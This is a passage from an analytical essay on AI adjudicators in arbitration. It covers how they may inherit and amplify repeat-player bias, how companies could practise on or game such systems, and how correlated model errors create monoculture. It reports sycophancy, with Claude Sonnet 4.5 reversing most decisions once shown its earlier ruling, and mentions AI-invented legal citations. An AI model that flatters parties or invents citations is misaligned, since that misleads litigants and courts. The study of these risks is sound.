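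If companies whose contracts contain a particular sentence won more often than the facts of their cases would predict, the sentence helps predict the result. Training will then increase the sentence's influence, even if the model has no concept of a repeat player.

One-shot parties can also be recognisable from their submissions. Employees without a lawyer won only 10% of their AAA cases between 2010 and 2016, and their submissions probably looked different from a law firm's. Many of these employees may have had weak claims, but a model trained on those awards could learn that short, informal or badly organised submissions lose, and then rule against a worker whose claim is strong but badly written.

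Engineers can't delete all the clues, because many of them are part of the dispute. For example, the arbitrator may have to interpret the late-fee clause. A lender may also deserve to win more often because a good lawyer wrote its standard contract. Engineers can measure the problem by training a second model to identify repeat players from the anonymised files. If that model is accurate, the AI adjudicator could also identify them.

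### Claims that leave no award

A model trained on awards learns nothing from claims that consumers settled, withdrew or never filed. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A court predicting which defendants will miss trial can learn only from those whom judges released, since the others had no chance to miss it. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) applies the idea to lawsuits, warning that a model trained without settled cases may be unrepresentative because cases do not settle at random.

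An arbitration award is one arbitrator's opinion about who should win, not a fact like whether a released defendant came to court. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* notes that a judgment nobody appealed may differ from what a higher court would have decided. Losing parties can rarely appeal an award, so mistaken awards enter the training data looking just like correct ones.

A model trained on awards can learn a false rule because settled claims are missing from them. Suppose 50 customers complain that a phone company kept charging them after they had cancelled, and each has an email proving the cancellation. The company checks its records and finds that four of them later reactivated their accounts. It settles with the other 46, contests these four claims and wins. The only awards involving a cancellation email are then four losses for customers. If the awards mention the reactivations,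 a model can learn that these explain the losses, but if they deny the claims without explanation, it may learn that a cancellation email is worth very little.

Statisticians have methods for reconstructing missing outcomes, but they work badly here because the company acted on information that nobody else had. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this kind of problem. Researchers can calculate a single figure for the full set of cases if two conditions hold:

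- Among cases with the same recorded facts, the ones with known outcomes are no different from the rest.
- Every type of case has some chance of producing a known outcome.

A company that settles the claims it expects to lose breaks the first condition. If it settles every claim of one type, it also breaks the second condition.

When the conditions fail, researchers may be able to calculate only a range, which can be too wide to be useful. In the earlier example, a company faced 100 claims and settled 40 strong ones, and claimants won 13 of the other 60. If an arbitrator had decided all 100, claimants could have won anywhere from 13 to 53, and the awards alone do not narrow that range.

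Training on awards also gives companies a new reason to settle. Awards normally bind only the parties, but once an operator trains a system on them, each loss by a company may slightly improve the chances of later claimants. A repeat player could then settle the cases likely to produce unfavorable awards, as Galanter described repeat players doing in court.

Suppose a company expects to lose 50 claims and settles each for $2,000 more than it otherwise would, spending an extra $100,000 in total. If keeping these losses out of the training data lowers later claimants' chances of winning by one percentage point, the company saves an expected $500,000 over its next 5,000 claims of $10,000 each. A one-shot party would gain nothing from paying extra to settle, because it has no later cases.

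In Horton and Chandrasekher's consumer data, six companies accounted for 23% of the awards, so a few heavy users could noticeably change what a system learned about disputes with lenders. Fifty awards would hardly matter if the collection were drawn evenly from thousands of companies. The prediction that a company would try to influence the system is based on incentives, and it holds only if the company knows that the operator trains on its awards.

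Research on criminal law suggests that filling the gaps with invented cases in which the under-represented side wins can backfire. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, point out that the judgments used to train models mostly end in conviction and describe the facts from the prosecution's side. An earlier team had tried to correct the imbalance by training a model on real cases rewritten as acquittals. When Jeong and Lee tested that model on real acquittals from South Korea, it predicted a guilty verdict in 83% of them. They think it had learned signs of innocence that appear only in the rewritten cases.

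Their remedy, which requires no extra training, was to have the model play a defence lawyer as well as a judge, with the lawyer looking for reasonable doubt at each stage of the reasoning. This reduced the error rate on the South Korean acquittals to 17%. On another set of cases, adding the lawyer cut wrongful findings of guilt from 53% to 11% but raised wrongful acquittals from 4% to 34%. That kind of trade is acceptable in criminal law because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than acquitting a guilty one. In an ordinary contract dispute, a mistake against the company counts as much as a mistake against the customer, so an operator would find the same trade much harder to justify.

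### How a small gap can become a large one

Even a model that learned past win rates perfectly could favour repeat players more than the arbitrators did. For example, in a group of equally strong consumer claims, arbitrators might have found for the consumer 55% of the time against one-shot companies and 45% of the time against repeat players, a gap of 10 points. A system that always picks the more likely result would widen the gap to 100 points, because it would find for every consumer facing a one-shot company and against every consumer facing a repeat player.

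With human arbitrators, some consumers in each group got a generous arbitrator and others a strict one, so both groups won some cases. The system removes the variation between arbitrators and leaves only the difference between the groups.

The gap grows this much only because 55% and 45% are on opposite sides of 50%. If the rates had been 70% and 60%, the system would have ruled for every consumer and the gap would have disappeared. The effect on a whole caseload therefore depends on how many cases are close. The table shows five equal-sized groups of claims, each with a 10-point gap under human arbitrators.

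| Strength of claim | Arbitrators: consumer wins against one-shot companies | Arbitrators: consumer wins against repeat players | System: against one-shot companies | System: against repeat players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 85% | 75% | All win | All win |
| Strong | 70% | 60% | All win | All win |
| Even | 55% | 45% | All win | All lose |
| Weak | 40% | 30% | All lose | All lose |
| Very weak | 25% | 15% | All lose | All lose |
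| All claims | 55% | 45% | 60% | 40% |

The gap across the whole caseload doubles from 10 points to 20. All of it now comes from the even claims, where the company's identity decides every case.

Arbitrus.ai comes close to this rule, because its classifiers vote on a result and the winning result becomes the decision. A language model set to give its most likely answer every time may behave similarly. The effect is weaker for the sum awarded, because a model can predict an amount between nothing and the full claim. If arbitrators awarded consumers an average of 55% of the amount they claimed against one-shot companies and 45% against repeat players, a model could copy those averages and leave the gap at 10 percentage points.

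An operator could preserve the old win rates by drawing each result at random, but few parties would accept an award decided by lottery. It would be better to prevent the system from distinguishing between the two kinds of company. The system would then have to treat all the even claims alike, whichever way it decided them. This is difficult because contracts and briefs contain clues about which kind of company is involved.

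### When a system learns from its own awards

Operators will probably want to update their systems with newer awards, and eventually the systems will have drafted many of those awards. Researchers use the term performative prediction for cases like this, where acting on a model's predictions changes the data people later collect.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines this idea with the problem of missing outcomes. In one of its examples, a model accepts only one kind of applicant, and all the observed outcomes are good. Retraining on those outcomes can't show whether the model was right to reject everyone else. An AI adjudicator could cause a similar problem. If lawyers learn that it rarely accepts a certain argument, they will stop bringing claims that depend on that argument, and the operator will get no new awards that might correct the system.

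A simple formula shows how an unearned gap in win rates could change each time an operator retrains:

next gap = (1 − h) × k × current gap

The model's amplification, k, is the gap in its draft awards divided by the gap in the awards it learned from. If k is 1.3, the gap in the drafts is 30% larger. Human reviewers correct a share, h, of the gap before they sign.

Suppose the gap starts at 5 points, k is 1.3 and h is 0.1. The gap in the drafts is 6.5 points, reviewers remove 10% of it, and 5.85 points remain in the signed awards. The operator then trains the next version on those awards. The table shows the gap over five rounds when reviewers remove 10% of it and when they remove 30%.

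| Round of retraining | Gap if h = 0.1 | Gap if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 3.1 |

The gap stays the same when h equals 1 − 1/k, which is about 23% with these illustrative numbers. Reviewers from the same roster as the original arbitrators may share the bias and correct none of it.

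Researchers disagree about whether k is above 1. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* argues that models typically exaggerate the biases in their training data, which would put k above 1. But in the experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), new models learned to imitate the outputs of earlier ones, and their traits mostly stayed at the same strength or faded, which would put k at about 1 or below.

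Both could be right, because one compares models with the human data they learned from and the other compares each model with its predecessor. Suppose k is 1.3 in the first round, when the system learns from human arbitrators, and 1 after that. If reviewers correct 10%, the gap would rise to 5.9 points, then fall to 3.8 by the fifth round.

The same experiments were less reassuring about preference training, in which developers reward one answer over another. Repeatedly training a single model to behave more like its previous version and less like the original could strengthen its traits from round to round. When traits grew, the model also tended to produce garbled text, such as repeated fragments or strings of emoji, which any arbitrator would notice in a draft award. But a drop of a few percentage points in consumers' win rate would not be visible to anyone reading one award at a time.

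*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* also warns that a trait can easily grow if a provider keeps updating a model on user feedback that rewards that trait. Operators of AI adjudicators should take this seriously, because repeat players would use the system most and could supply most of the feedback.

New awards by human arbitrators would limit the loop. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which studies social bias in models that train repeatedly on model-written text, cites evidence that how much such models degrade depends partly on how much human data remains in the mix. If half the awards in each round of training came from human arbitrators, and the gap in those awards stayed at 5 points, then with k at 1.3 and h at 0.1 the gap in the system's awards would level off at about 7 points instead of reaching 11 and continuing to grow. This limit would weaken as AI adjudicators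 took over more of the caseload.

### A test on domain name disputes

A model can also favour one side without any special training on awards. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on 351 domain name disputes that WIPO resolved in 2021. The complainants, who were trademark owners, won 234 of the disputes, or 67%.

The researchers used language models to summarise each decision without its result, then asked the three models which side was stronger. They tried three sets of instructions. Under the simplest, the models only had to name the stronger side. Under the next, they also had to rule on each demand, and under the most detailed, they had to rate every argument as strong or weak before choosing.

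All three models picked the complainant too often. Mistral picked the complainant in all but two of the disputes. Llama did best when given the most detailed instructions, but even then it picked the domain owner in only 31% of the disputes that the owner had won, or about 36 of 117. Its overall accuracy was 72%, compared with 67% for a program that always chose the complainant. These figures imply that Llama picked the complainant in about 85% of the disputes.

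Pawar and colleagues left identifying the cause to future work. The models' general training may have included WIPO's published decisions. WIPO issued 3,681 decisions in English that year, and the researchers kept only the 351 in which the domain owner had formally responded. When nobody responds, the complainant very often gets the domain name, so training on the full set would push a model toward predicting that complainants win. The complainants may also have had better lawyers, who wrote more persuasive arguments. The order of the arguments might have mattered too, because the instructions presented the complainant's side first. Researchers could easily test that by reversing the order.

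The summaries came from decisions written by people who already knew who had won, so they may have been slanted toward the winner. That slant should have made winning domain owners easier to recognise, but the models missed most of them.

The same models judged 104 car-insurance disputes from India, 66% of which policyholders had won. With the most detailed instructions, a majority vote of the three models was right in 80% of the disputes. Pawar and colleagues reported no similar bias in these cases. Because insurers are classic repeat players, this is some evidence against a general tendency to side with large companies. Neither set of results measures repeat-player advantage, since the researchers did not compare frequent complainants or insurers with occasional ones. The models were also far weaker than those available by the end of 2026.

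### Whether a system that reasons would copy past win rates

Supporters of AI adjudicators can reply that a capable system can decide a case by applying the contract to the evidence, without predicting the result from past win rates. If a contract gives customers ten days to report a defect and a customer reports one on the eighth day, that customer has met the deadline, however many earlier customers lost.

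The insurance disputes partly support this reply. With the simplest instructions, Mistral was right 44% of the time, which was worse than always choosing the policyholder. When it had to rate each argument first, its accuracy rose to 77%. But the same instructions left its accuracy in the domain name disputes at 67%, so asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably remove a bias.

Jeong and Lee found that more structured reasoning could make a model more likely to find innocent defendants guilty. When they asked only for a verdict, the model found 30% of innocent defendants guilty. When it had to extract the elements of the offence and work through three stages of legal analysis, the figure rose to 53%. Its verdicts still improved overall, because it became far better at identifying guilty defendants.

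The reply is most convincing in clear cases. In a close case, such as when the contract is vague or a document is missing, the system needs default assumptions about who has to prove what and how far to trust a company's records. The two versions of Claude that judged Lemon's customer disputes differed on such an assumption. A system that learns from past awards could easily pick up its defaults from them. The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI arbitrator "reflects real arbitrator logic", and the more closely it does, the more likely it is to share arbitrators' biases.

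An operator could resolve much of this disagreement with one experiment. It would build two versions of its system, identical except that only one had learned from past awards. Independent experts would choose new disputes with equally strong claims, half against repeat players and half against one-shot companies. Both versions would then decide every dispute.

Suppose claimants won 50% of the time against both kinds of company when the version without awards decided. When the version with awards decided, they won 54% of the time against one-shot companies and 46% against repeat players. The awards would then have caused an 8-point gap. If both versions produced the gap, it would have to come from the underlying model, the instructions or the documents in the cases. If neither did, the supporters would be right, at least about disputes like these.

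Outsiders can't run this experiment without the operator's help, because the operator holds the awards. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the AAA has told users that it detected and corrected biases while developing its system. The AAA could make that assurance much more informative by publishing which biases it found, how large they were and whether it compared repeat players with one-shot parties.

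## How frequent users can prepare for an AI adjudicator

A repeat player can gain an advantage even if the AI adjudicator has learned no bias from past awards. It can argue better than its opponents, practise on the system before a real dispute, and write contracts that suit the way the system interprets them. None of this requires the system to recognise the company. One-shot parties can do some of it too, and cheap AI help may let them do much more.

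### How much a better argument helps

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured where AI models fall between never being moved by argument and always siding with the better advocate. A decision-maker at the first extreme would make hearings pointless, and one at the second would reward whichever party could afford the better advocate.

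The researchers wanted legal questions with no obvious answer, so they used 15 appeals in which the original judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The researchers then gave the facts and one argument from each side to 20 AI judges. Some judges were different models, and others were the same model with more or less reasoning allowed.

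The advocates took either side at random, so a judge that paid no attention to the arguments would have given each of them about half the wins. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability, for any two advocates, as:

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won, and n is the number they argued against each other. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the score is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25, so that advocate's win rate is 25 percentage points above half. A score of 0 means the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them won every case.

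All 20 judges were persuadable. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the range was 63% to just over 90%. The large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) were steadier than most. When they judged, the strongest advocate beat the weakest 66% to 79% of the time.

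These cases were designed to be close, and a better argument should matter much less when the contract and the evidence are clear. Suppose 30% of a company's 500 disputes are close, and better arguments raise its win rate in those from 50% to 70%. It would win 30 more disputes, or 6% of its caseload. Companies already make a similar gain by using good lawyers before human arbitrators. Suttle and Lillis did not give the same arguments to human judges, so their results can't show whether AI makes the gain larger or smaller.

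A low persuadability score is not always a good sign. The judge with the lowest score, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, seemed hard to persuade because its choices were close to random. It changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, compared with 11% to 18% for the large commercial models.

Eight of the 20 judges tended to favour a side based on the order of presentation, and five of those eight favoured the second side. In a consumer's claim, the company is normally second, so an operator that always presented the claimant first could accidentally give companies a small advantage. The operator could avoid this by running every case in both orders and sending any with conflicting results to a person.

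### When only one side makes an argument

Many people without lawyers send in receipts and a complaint but make no legal argument. In one experiment that resembles this situation, Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide a case from the facts alone, then presented the facts again with an argument for the side that had lost and nothing from the other side.

The large commercial models changed their decisions in 7% to 19% of these trials, compared with 29% to 93% for the other judges. The operator's choice of model therefore matters a lot to a consumer who can't write a legal argument, apart from any bias the model has toward companies.

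When the researchers also included the judge's earlier decision in the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself in more than half of trials, up from fewer than a fifth. Suttle and Lillis connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. If an operator let parties respond to a provisional decision, the party that always responded could benefit from this tendency. The AAA's procedure avoids this risk because the parties never see the draft award.

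### Legal content and style

If strong advocates win because they raise legal points that weaker ones miss, a one-shot party could catch up by learning those points, and the decisions might improve as well. If strong advocates win mainly through style, better writing changes the result without telling the judge anything new.

Suttle and Lillis tested this by having an AI advocate argue against itself. One version received a summary of the lawyers' arguments in the real case, and the other received only the facts and the legal question. The version with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with win rates between 51% and 68%. If the summary made no difference, that version would come out ahead in all eight about once in 256 attempts. The summary helped GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, more than it helped GPT-5.1.

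Legal content therefore matters, but Suttle and Lillis could not determine how much it matters compared with style. They also asked two law graduates to choose the more persuasive argument in each of 180 pairs. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, and neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, little better than chance, so their choices are a weak benchmark for the AI judges. Still, the AI judges may be responding to features that trained lawyers do not notice or value.

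The kind of argument that wins also seems to depend on the judge. The side that made more separate arguments won 43% to 45% of the time when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, and 55% to 59% of the time with the four Qwen configurations. A lawyer who trusted these figures would cut the weaker points from a brief for Gemini but keep them in a brief for Qwen.

These are only correlations, since an advocate that makes more arguments may differ in other ways. A better test would be to add one weak argument to an otherwise identical brief and see whether the result changed. A company with hundreds of old disputes on file could run that test if it had access to the system.

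### Practising on the system

The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s Resolution Simulator gives parties much of that access. The AAA first announced it for construction disputes, and later gave August 2026 as the launch date for a tool covering documents-only commercial and construction cases. The AAA's *Resolution Simulator* page lists the intended users as "legal teams, businesses, and counsel". It gives no price, but potential customers can request a demonstration.

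The AAA trained its simulation tool on its own case data and awards. A single party uploads the claims, evidence and legal authorities for both sides, then corrects the tool's summaries and list of issues. The tool analyzes each issue, with references to the documents, and produces a non-binding simulated decision.

Because the simulator shares the AI arbitrator's reasoning, a company that has used it on similar disputes will have seen simulated versions of the issue analysis and draft award that stay hidden in a real case. Its opponent may not know what the system tends to give weight to.

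The simulation predicts the AI's draft, not the award that an arbitrator eventually signs, because no human arbitrator takes part in it. It is most useful if arbitrators rarely change the drafts.

The user also has to give the tool the other side's case. Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* warns that the tool may reinforce its user's story. A repeat player can avoid this more easily because it has seen hundreds of similar claims and can reconstruct the opponent's case fairly accurately. A one-shot party has probably never seen the company's standard defence.

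### What preparation costs per case

Most of the cost of preparation is fixed, so the cost per dispute falls as the number of disputes rises. Suppose a company spends $60,000 on simulations and lawyers' time to find out which kind of brief works best, then $200 per dispute to apply what it learned. If each dispute is worth $20,000 and the better brief raises the company's chance of winning by three percentage points, the expected gain is $600 per dispute.

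| Number of disputes | Cost per dispute | Expected gain per dispute | Net result per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,200 | $600 | −$59,600 |
| 50 | $1,400 | $600 | −$800 |
| 150 | $600 | $600 | $0 |
| 500 | $320 | $600 | +$280 |

With 500 disputes, the company comes out $140,000 ahead. The figures are invented, but any large fixed cost would produce the same pattern. A party with one dispute would sensibly skip the study and perhaps buy a single simulation. The simulation could help it decide whether to settle, but would not show which style of brief usually works better.

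Companies also study human arbitrators, but what they learn is harder to reuse. If 500 disputes go to 100 arbitrators, each hears an average of five, and what a company learns about one arbitrator's habits helps in only those five. If one AI adjudicator hears all 500, what the company learns about it helps in every case. Companies could therefore find it worthwhile to study details of the AI that they wouldn't bother to investigate in an individual arbitrator.

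Updates to the AI system make this preparation less valuable. In the example, the company needs 150 disputes to recover its costs, so an update that made its findings useless after 100 would lose it money. But retesting should cost less than the original study, because the company can run its saved disputes through the new version and look for changes. Frequent updates also make outcomes less predictable for everyone else. An operator that wanted to reduce preparation could instead limit how many simulations each customer may run, or publish what it knows about the arguments the system favours.

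### Simulated decisions and settlement

A repeat player could also use simulations to put pressure on its opponents. Wolters Kluwer's article notes that a party with more resources could use a non-binding assessment to push the other side into a poor settlement. It compares the simulator with SCC Express, a service from the arbitration institute of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce. Both sides must agree to use that service, both present their case, and a human expert gives an assessment within 21 days.

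With a one-party simulator, a company could describe the dispute in ten slightly different ways and show its opponent only the most favourable result. A small contractor who received it would see a reasoned decision from the country's largest arbitration provider and would not know about the other nine. The AAA could reduce this risk by marking each result with the number of simulations the user has run on the same dispute.

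The tool can also help the weaker side. A contractor whose lawyer ran a simulation might learn that a claim was stronger than it looked and refuse a low offer. The simulation would be better than guessing, as long as the contractor could afford it.

### Writing contracts for a strict reader

Companies write the contracts that consumers and employees sign, so a decision-maker that applies the wording strictly will often favor the companies. Suppose a gym requires members to cancel by registered post, and a member recovering from surgery cancels by email. Some human arbitrators would look for a reason to excuse the member. If an AI adjudicator would not, the gym gains an advantage just by writing the clause.

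*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges on a case that required a choice between legal rules and sympathy. The judges had already decided the case in an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. A military officer was appealing a conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The precedent supported the conviction in some versions and favoured reversal in others. The officer was either remorseful and active in postwar reconciliation or openly contemptuous of the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn treated the precedent as legally relevant and the officer's character as irrelevant.

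The human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic officer, while the precedent had no significant effect on them. In 100 runs, GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and about 76% when it did not, and the officer's character made no significant difference. GPT-4o and the judges differed most clearly when the officer was sympathetic but the precedent supported conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, and the judges upheld it 40% of the time.

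However, GPT-4o did not follow precedent strictly, because it upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent suggested it should reverse. Posner and Saran suspect that it generally tends to uphold lower courts' decisions.

It was also hard to make GPT-4o more lenient. When Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account, it often mentioned the officer's good conduct and then dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to adopt legal realism, which gives weight to a decision's practical and moral effects, it still upheld the sympathetic officer's conviction whenever the precedent supported it. An operator's instruction to be flexible might therefore have little effect.

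Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with six newer models, each at two randomness settings, and got less uniform results. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient toward the sympathetic officer at both settings, and GPT-4.1 was more lenient at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher toward him at one setting, while Gemini 3 Pro, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no effect. Most models followed precedent, but GPT-4.1 went against it at one setting. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and may behave differently.

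The sympathetic details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. This casts doubt on Posner and Saran's suggestion that GPT-4o may have missed them because it could not process the full record and had to work partly from summaries.

The experiment used one criminal appeal and no contract, so applying it to the gym member takes some guesswork. Suttle and Lillis offer slightly closer evidence. Across all the judges in their study, advocates whose main argument relied on a rule's purpose had about 35% lower odds of winning than those whose main argument relied on its text. They warn that advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them, in which case they lose because their position is weak, not because of the type of argument they chose.

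Strict reading can also favour one-shot parties. Courts commonly interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, and consumer-protection laws override some contract terms. A system that applied these rules as strictly as it applied a cancellation clause would sometimes rule against companies that a lenient arbitrator would excuse. It would be equally strict with a company that missed its own deadline.

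The company can rewrite its contract after a dispute. If it loses because its late-fee clause is ambiguous, it can draft three replacements, simulate old disputes under each one and use the most successful version in all its new contracts. Its customers can accept the new clause or go elsewhere, but they can't test alternatives and insert their own.

### Whether AI help narrows the gap

In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the strongest advocate was generally GPT-5.1 and the weakest GPT-4o, both ordinary OpenAI models. A consumer can use a model like GPT-5.1 about as easily as a company can. If both sides submitted arguments from equally good models, most of the advantage from better argument would disappear, and this would cost far less than providing every consumer with a lawyer.

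People who now have no legal help have the most to gain from a chatbot. Employees without a lawyer do much worse in AAA arbitration than those with one, and weaker claims probably explain only part of the difference. A survey by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans get no help or not enough for 92% of their civil legal problems. For most of them, a chatbot would not replace any existing help, so it need not be as good as a lawyer to be useful.

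AI might also help weaker advocates more than strong ones. Posner and Saran cite two studies in which GPT significantly improved the exam results of lower-performing law students. But an exam question supplies all the relevant facts, while a consumer in a real dispute has to work out which facts matter, find the documents and notice what the company has left out. A chatbot can ask about these things, but the consumer has to know or find the answers.

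In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analysed 153 accounts that Reddit users had posted about using AI for legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. People used AI to research the law, draft and review documents, plan what to do, and get emotional support. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users to check the advice before they acted on it. Most accounts did not mention any checking. Owens and colleagues think many users trusted the advice because it was reassuring and sounded like a lawyer's.

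The study is better evidence about how people use AI than about whether it helps them. Reddit users are not typical of the public, and people may be more likely to post about a dramatic success or failure. Someone who checked the advice carefully may not have said so. Without a comparison group of similar people who had no AI help, the accounts can't show whether anyone's chances improved.

Unchecked advice can be harmful. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that courts are receiving more filings with citations that AI invented, and have penalised some of the people responsible. A company's lawyers can catch a false citation before they file a brief and will probably notice one in the consumer's brief too. A person without a lawyer is much less likely to catch a false citation in either side's brief.

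Even perfect advice would leave some of the company's advantages in place. A general chatbot can draw on a great deal of published law, but it has no record of how a particular AI adjudicator responded to the company's previous 400 disputes. Law firms that bring many similar claims could build up this knowledge for their clients, and consumer groups could do the same for people without lawyers. An arbitration provider could also give every one-shot party a free simulation that included the company's usual defence.

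Win rates could be a misleading measure of whether AI help works, because cheap help should encourage more people to file claims. Suppose 100 people file and 30 win. With AI help, 200 people file and 50 win. The win rate falls from 30% to 25%, even though 20 more people win.

A randomised trial could avoid this problem by recruiting people who had already filed claims, giving AI help to half of them and comparing the two halves' results. Researchers should report results against repeat players and one-shot companies separately. Suppose AI help raised claimants' win rate from 40% to 48% against one-shot companies, but only from 25% to 27% against repeat players, because the repeat players had prepared for the system. Claimants would do better against both kinds of company, but the repeat-player advantage would grow from 15 to 21 percentage points.

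## One system deciding many disputes

A single AI adjudicator will usually decide ten similar claims the same way, whereas ten arbitrators would usually disagree about some of them. This consistency changes the position of repeat players even if the system has no bias and nobody has practised on it.

### Providers, models and training awards

One provider can handle most disputes, or several providers can rely on the same underlying model. Providers with different models could also adapt them using the same past awards, and the models would then inherit the same errors from those awards.

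Most of the evidence so far concerns a single provider, the AAA. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described its AI arbitrator as the first tool that a major arbitral institution had deployed to generate awards. The plaintiffs in *Stephens* allege that the AAA also handles nearly all consumer arbitration. Even if they are right, this does not mean that one AI system decides those cases, because the AI arbitrator does not take consumer cases yet.

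The evidence for a single underlying model is weaker. The AAA's system runs on OpenAI models, and Arbitrus.ai uses models from OpenAI, Meta and others, so they overlap only partly. The AAA and Fortuna each train on their own collection of awards, and the AAA has little reason to share an archive that its rivals would like to have.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers took the word "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that decision-makers, such as employers screening applicants, can make worse decisions overall when they all rely on one algorithm. This can happen even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each would otherwise use and nothing unexpected goes wrong.

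This can happen because employers compete for the same people. Once one employer has hired the top name on a shared ranking, the next employer takes the second name and adds no judgement of its own. A separate assessment might have found someone the ranking had underrated. Arbitration is different because one customer's win does not use up a place that another customer wanted. If a shared system is right more often than the average arbitrator, it will make fewer mistakes in total.

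A second worry, that the same people or groups may get a bad result from every decision-maker, applies better here. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and Kumar, 2022) calls the extent to which this happens outcome homogenisation. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but that is little use if every employer has the same software. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have argued that exclusion on this scale is unfair to those excluded even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

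Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether shared components cause the problem. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Sharing a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended heavily on how the model was adapted. The study did not test legal disputes, but its results are a reason to watch for providers that pool their awards for training, as well as providers that rent the same model.

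An AI adjudicator can reject the same kind of claim ten times, such as every claim in which the customer's only proof is a screenshot. One-shot parties rarely bring a second dispute, so these claims will usually come from different customers, and only the company will see all ten results.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes systematic exclusion more likely. It also argues that monoculture can both reduce and increase people's agency, since a single algorithm may leave them less able to work for a better outcome but may also be easier to game. In arbitration, the repeat player would be better placed to game the system, while the one-shot party would lose more agency because it is more likely to need a second opinion.

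### How often models make the same mistakes

Providers could avoid much of this problem by using different models if those models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models, when two both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

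Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers who each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the difference overstates the harm.

The closest evidence to arbitration is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A few of the hardest questions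 were unfair because they referred to a document the models had not received or a ruling from after their training.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models really contains. The formula is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. Nine models from seven developers had an average correlation of 0.391 when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. That gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more similarly correlated models could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

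On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong. If the models had made errors independently at the same rates, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

People make correlated mistakes too. Kohli estimated that ten human votes on the same kinds of task were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, roughly twice as many as the models' votes were worth. Arbitrators who have read the same precedents and attended similar law schools may be less independent than the people who labelled the dataset Kohli used.

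Mixing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. The rate depends on each model's own error rate, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

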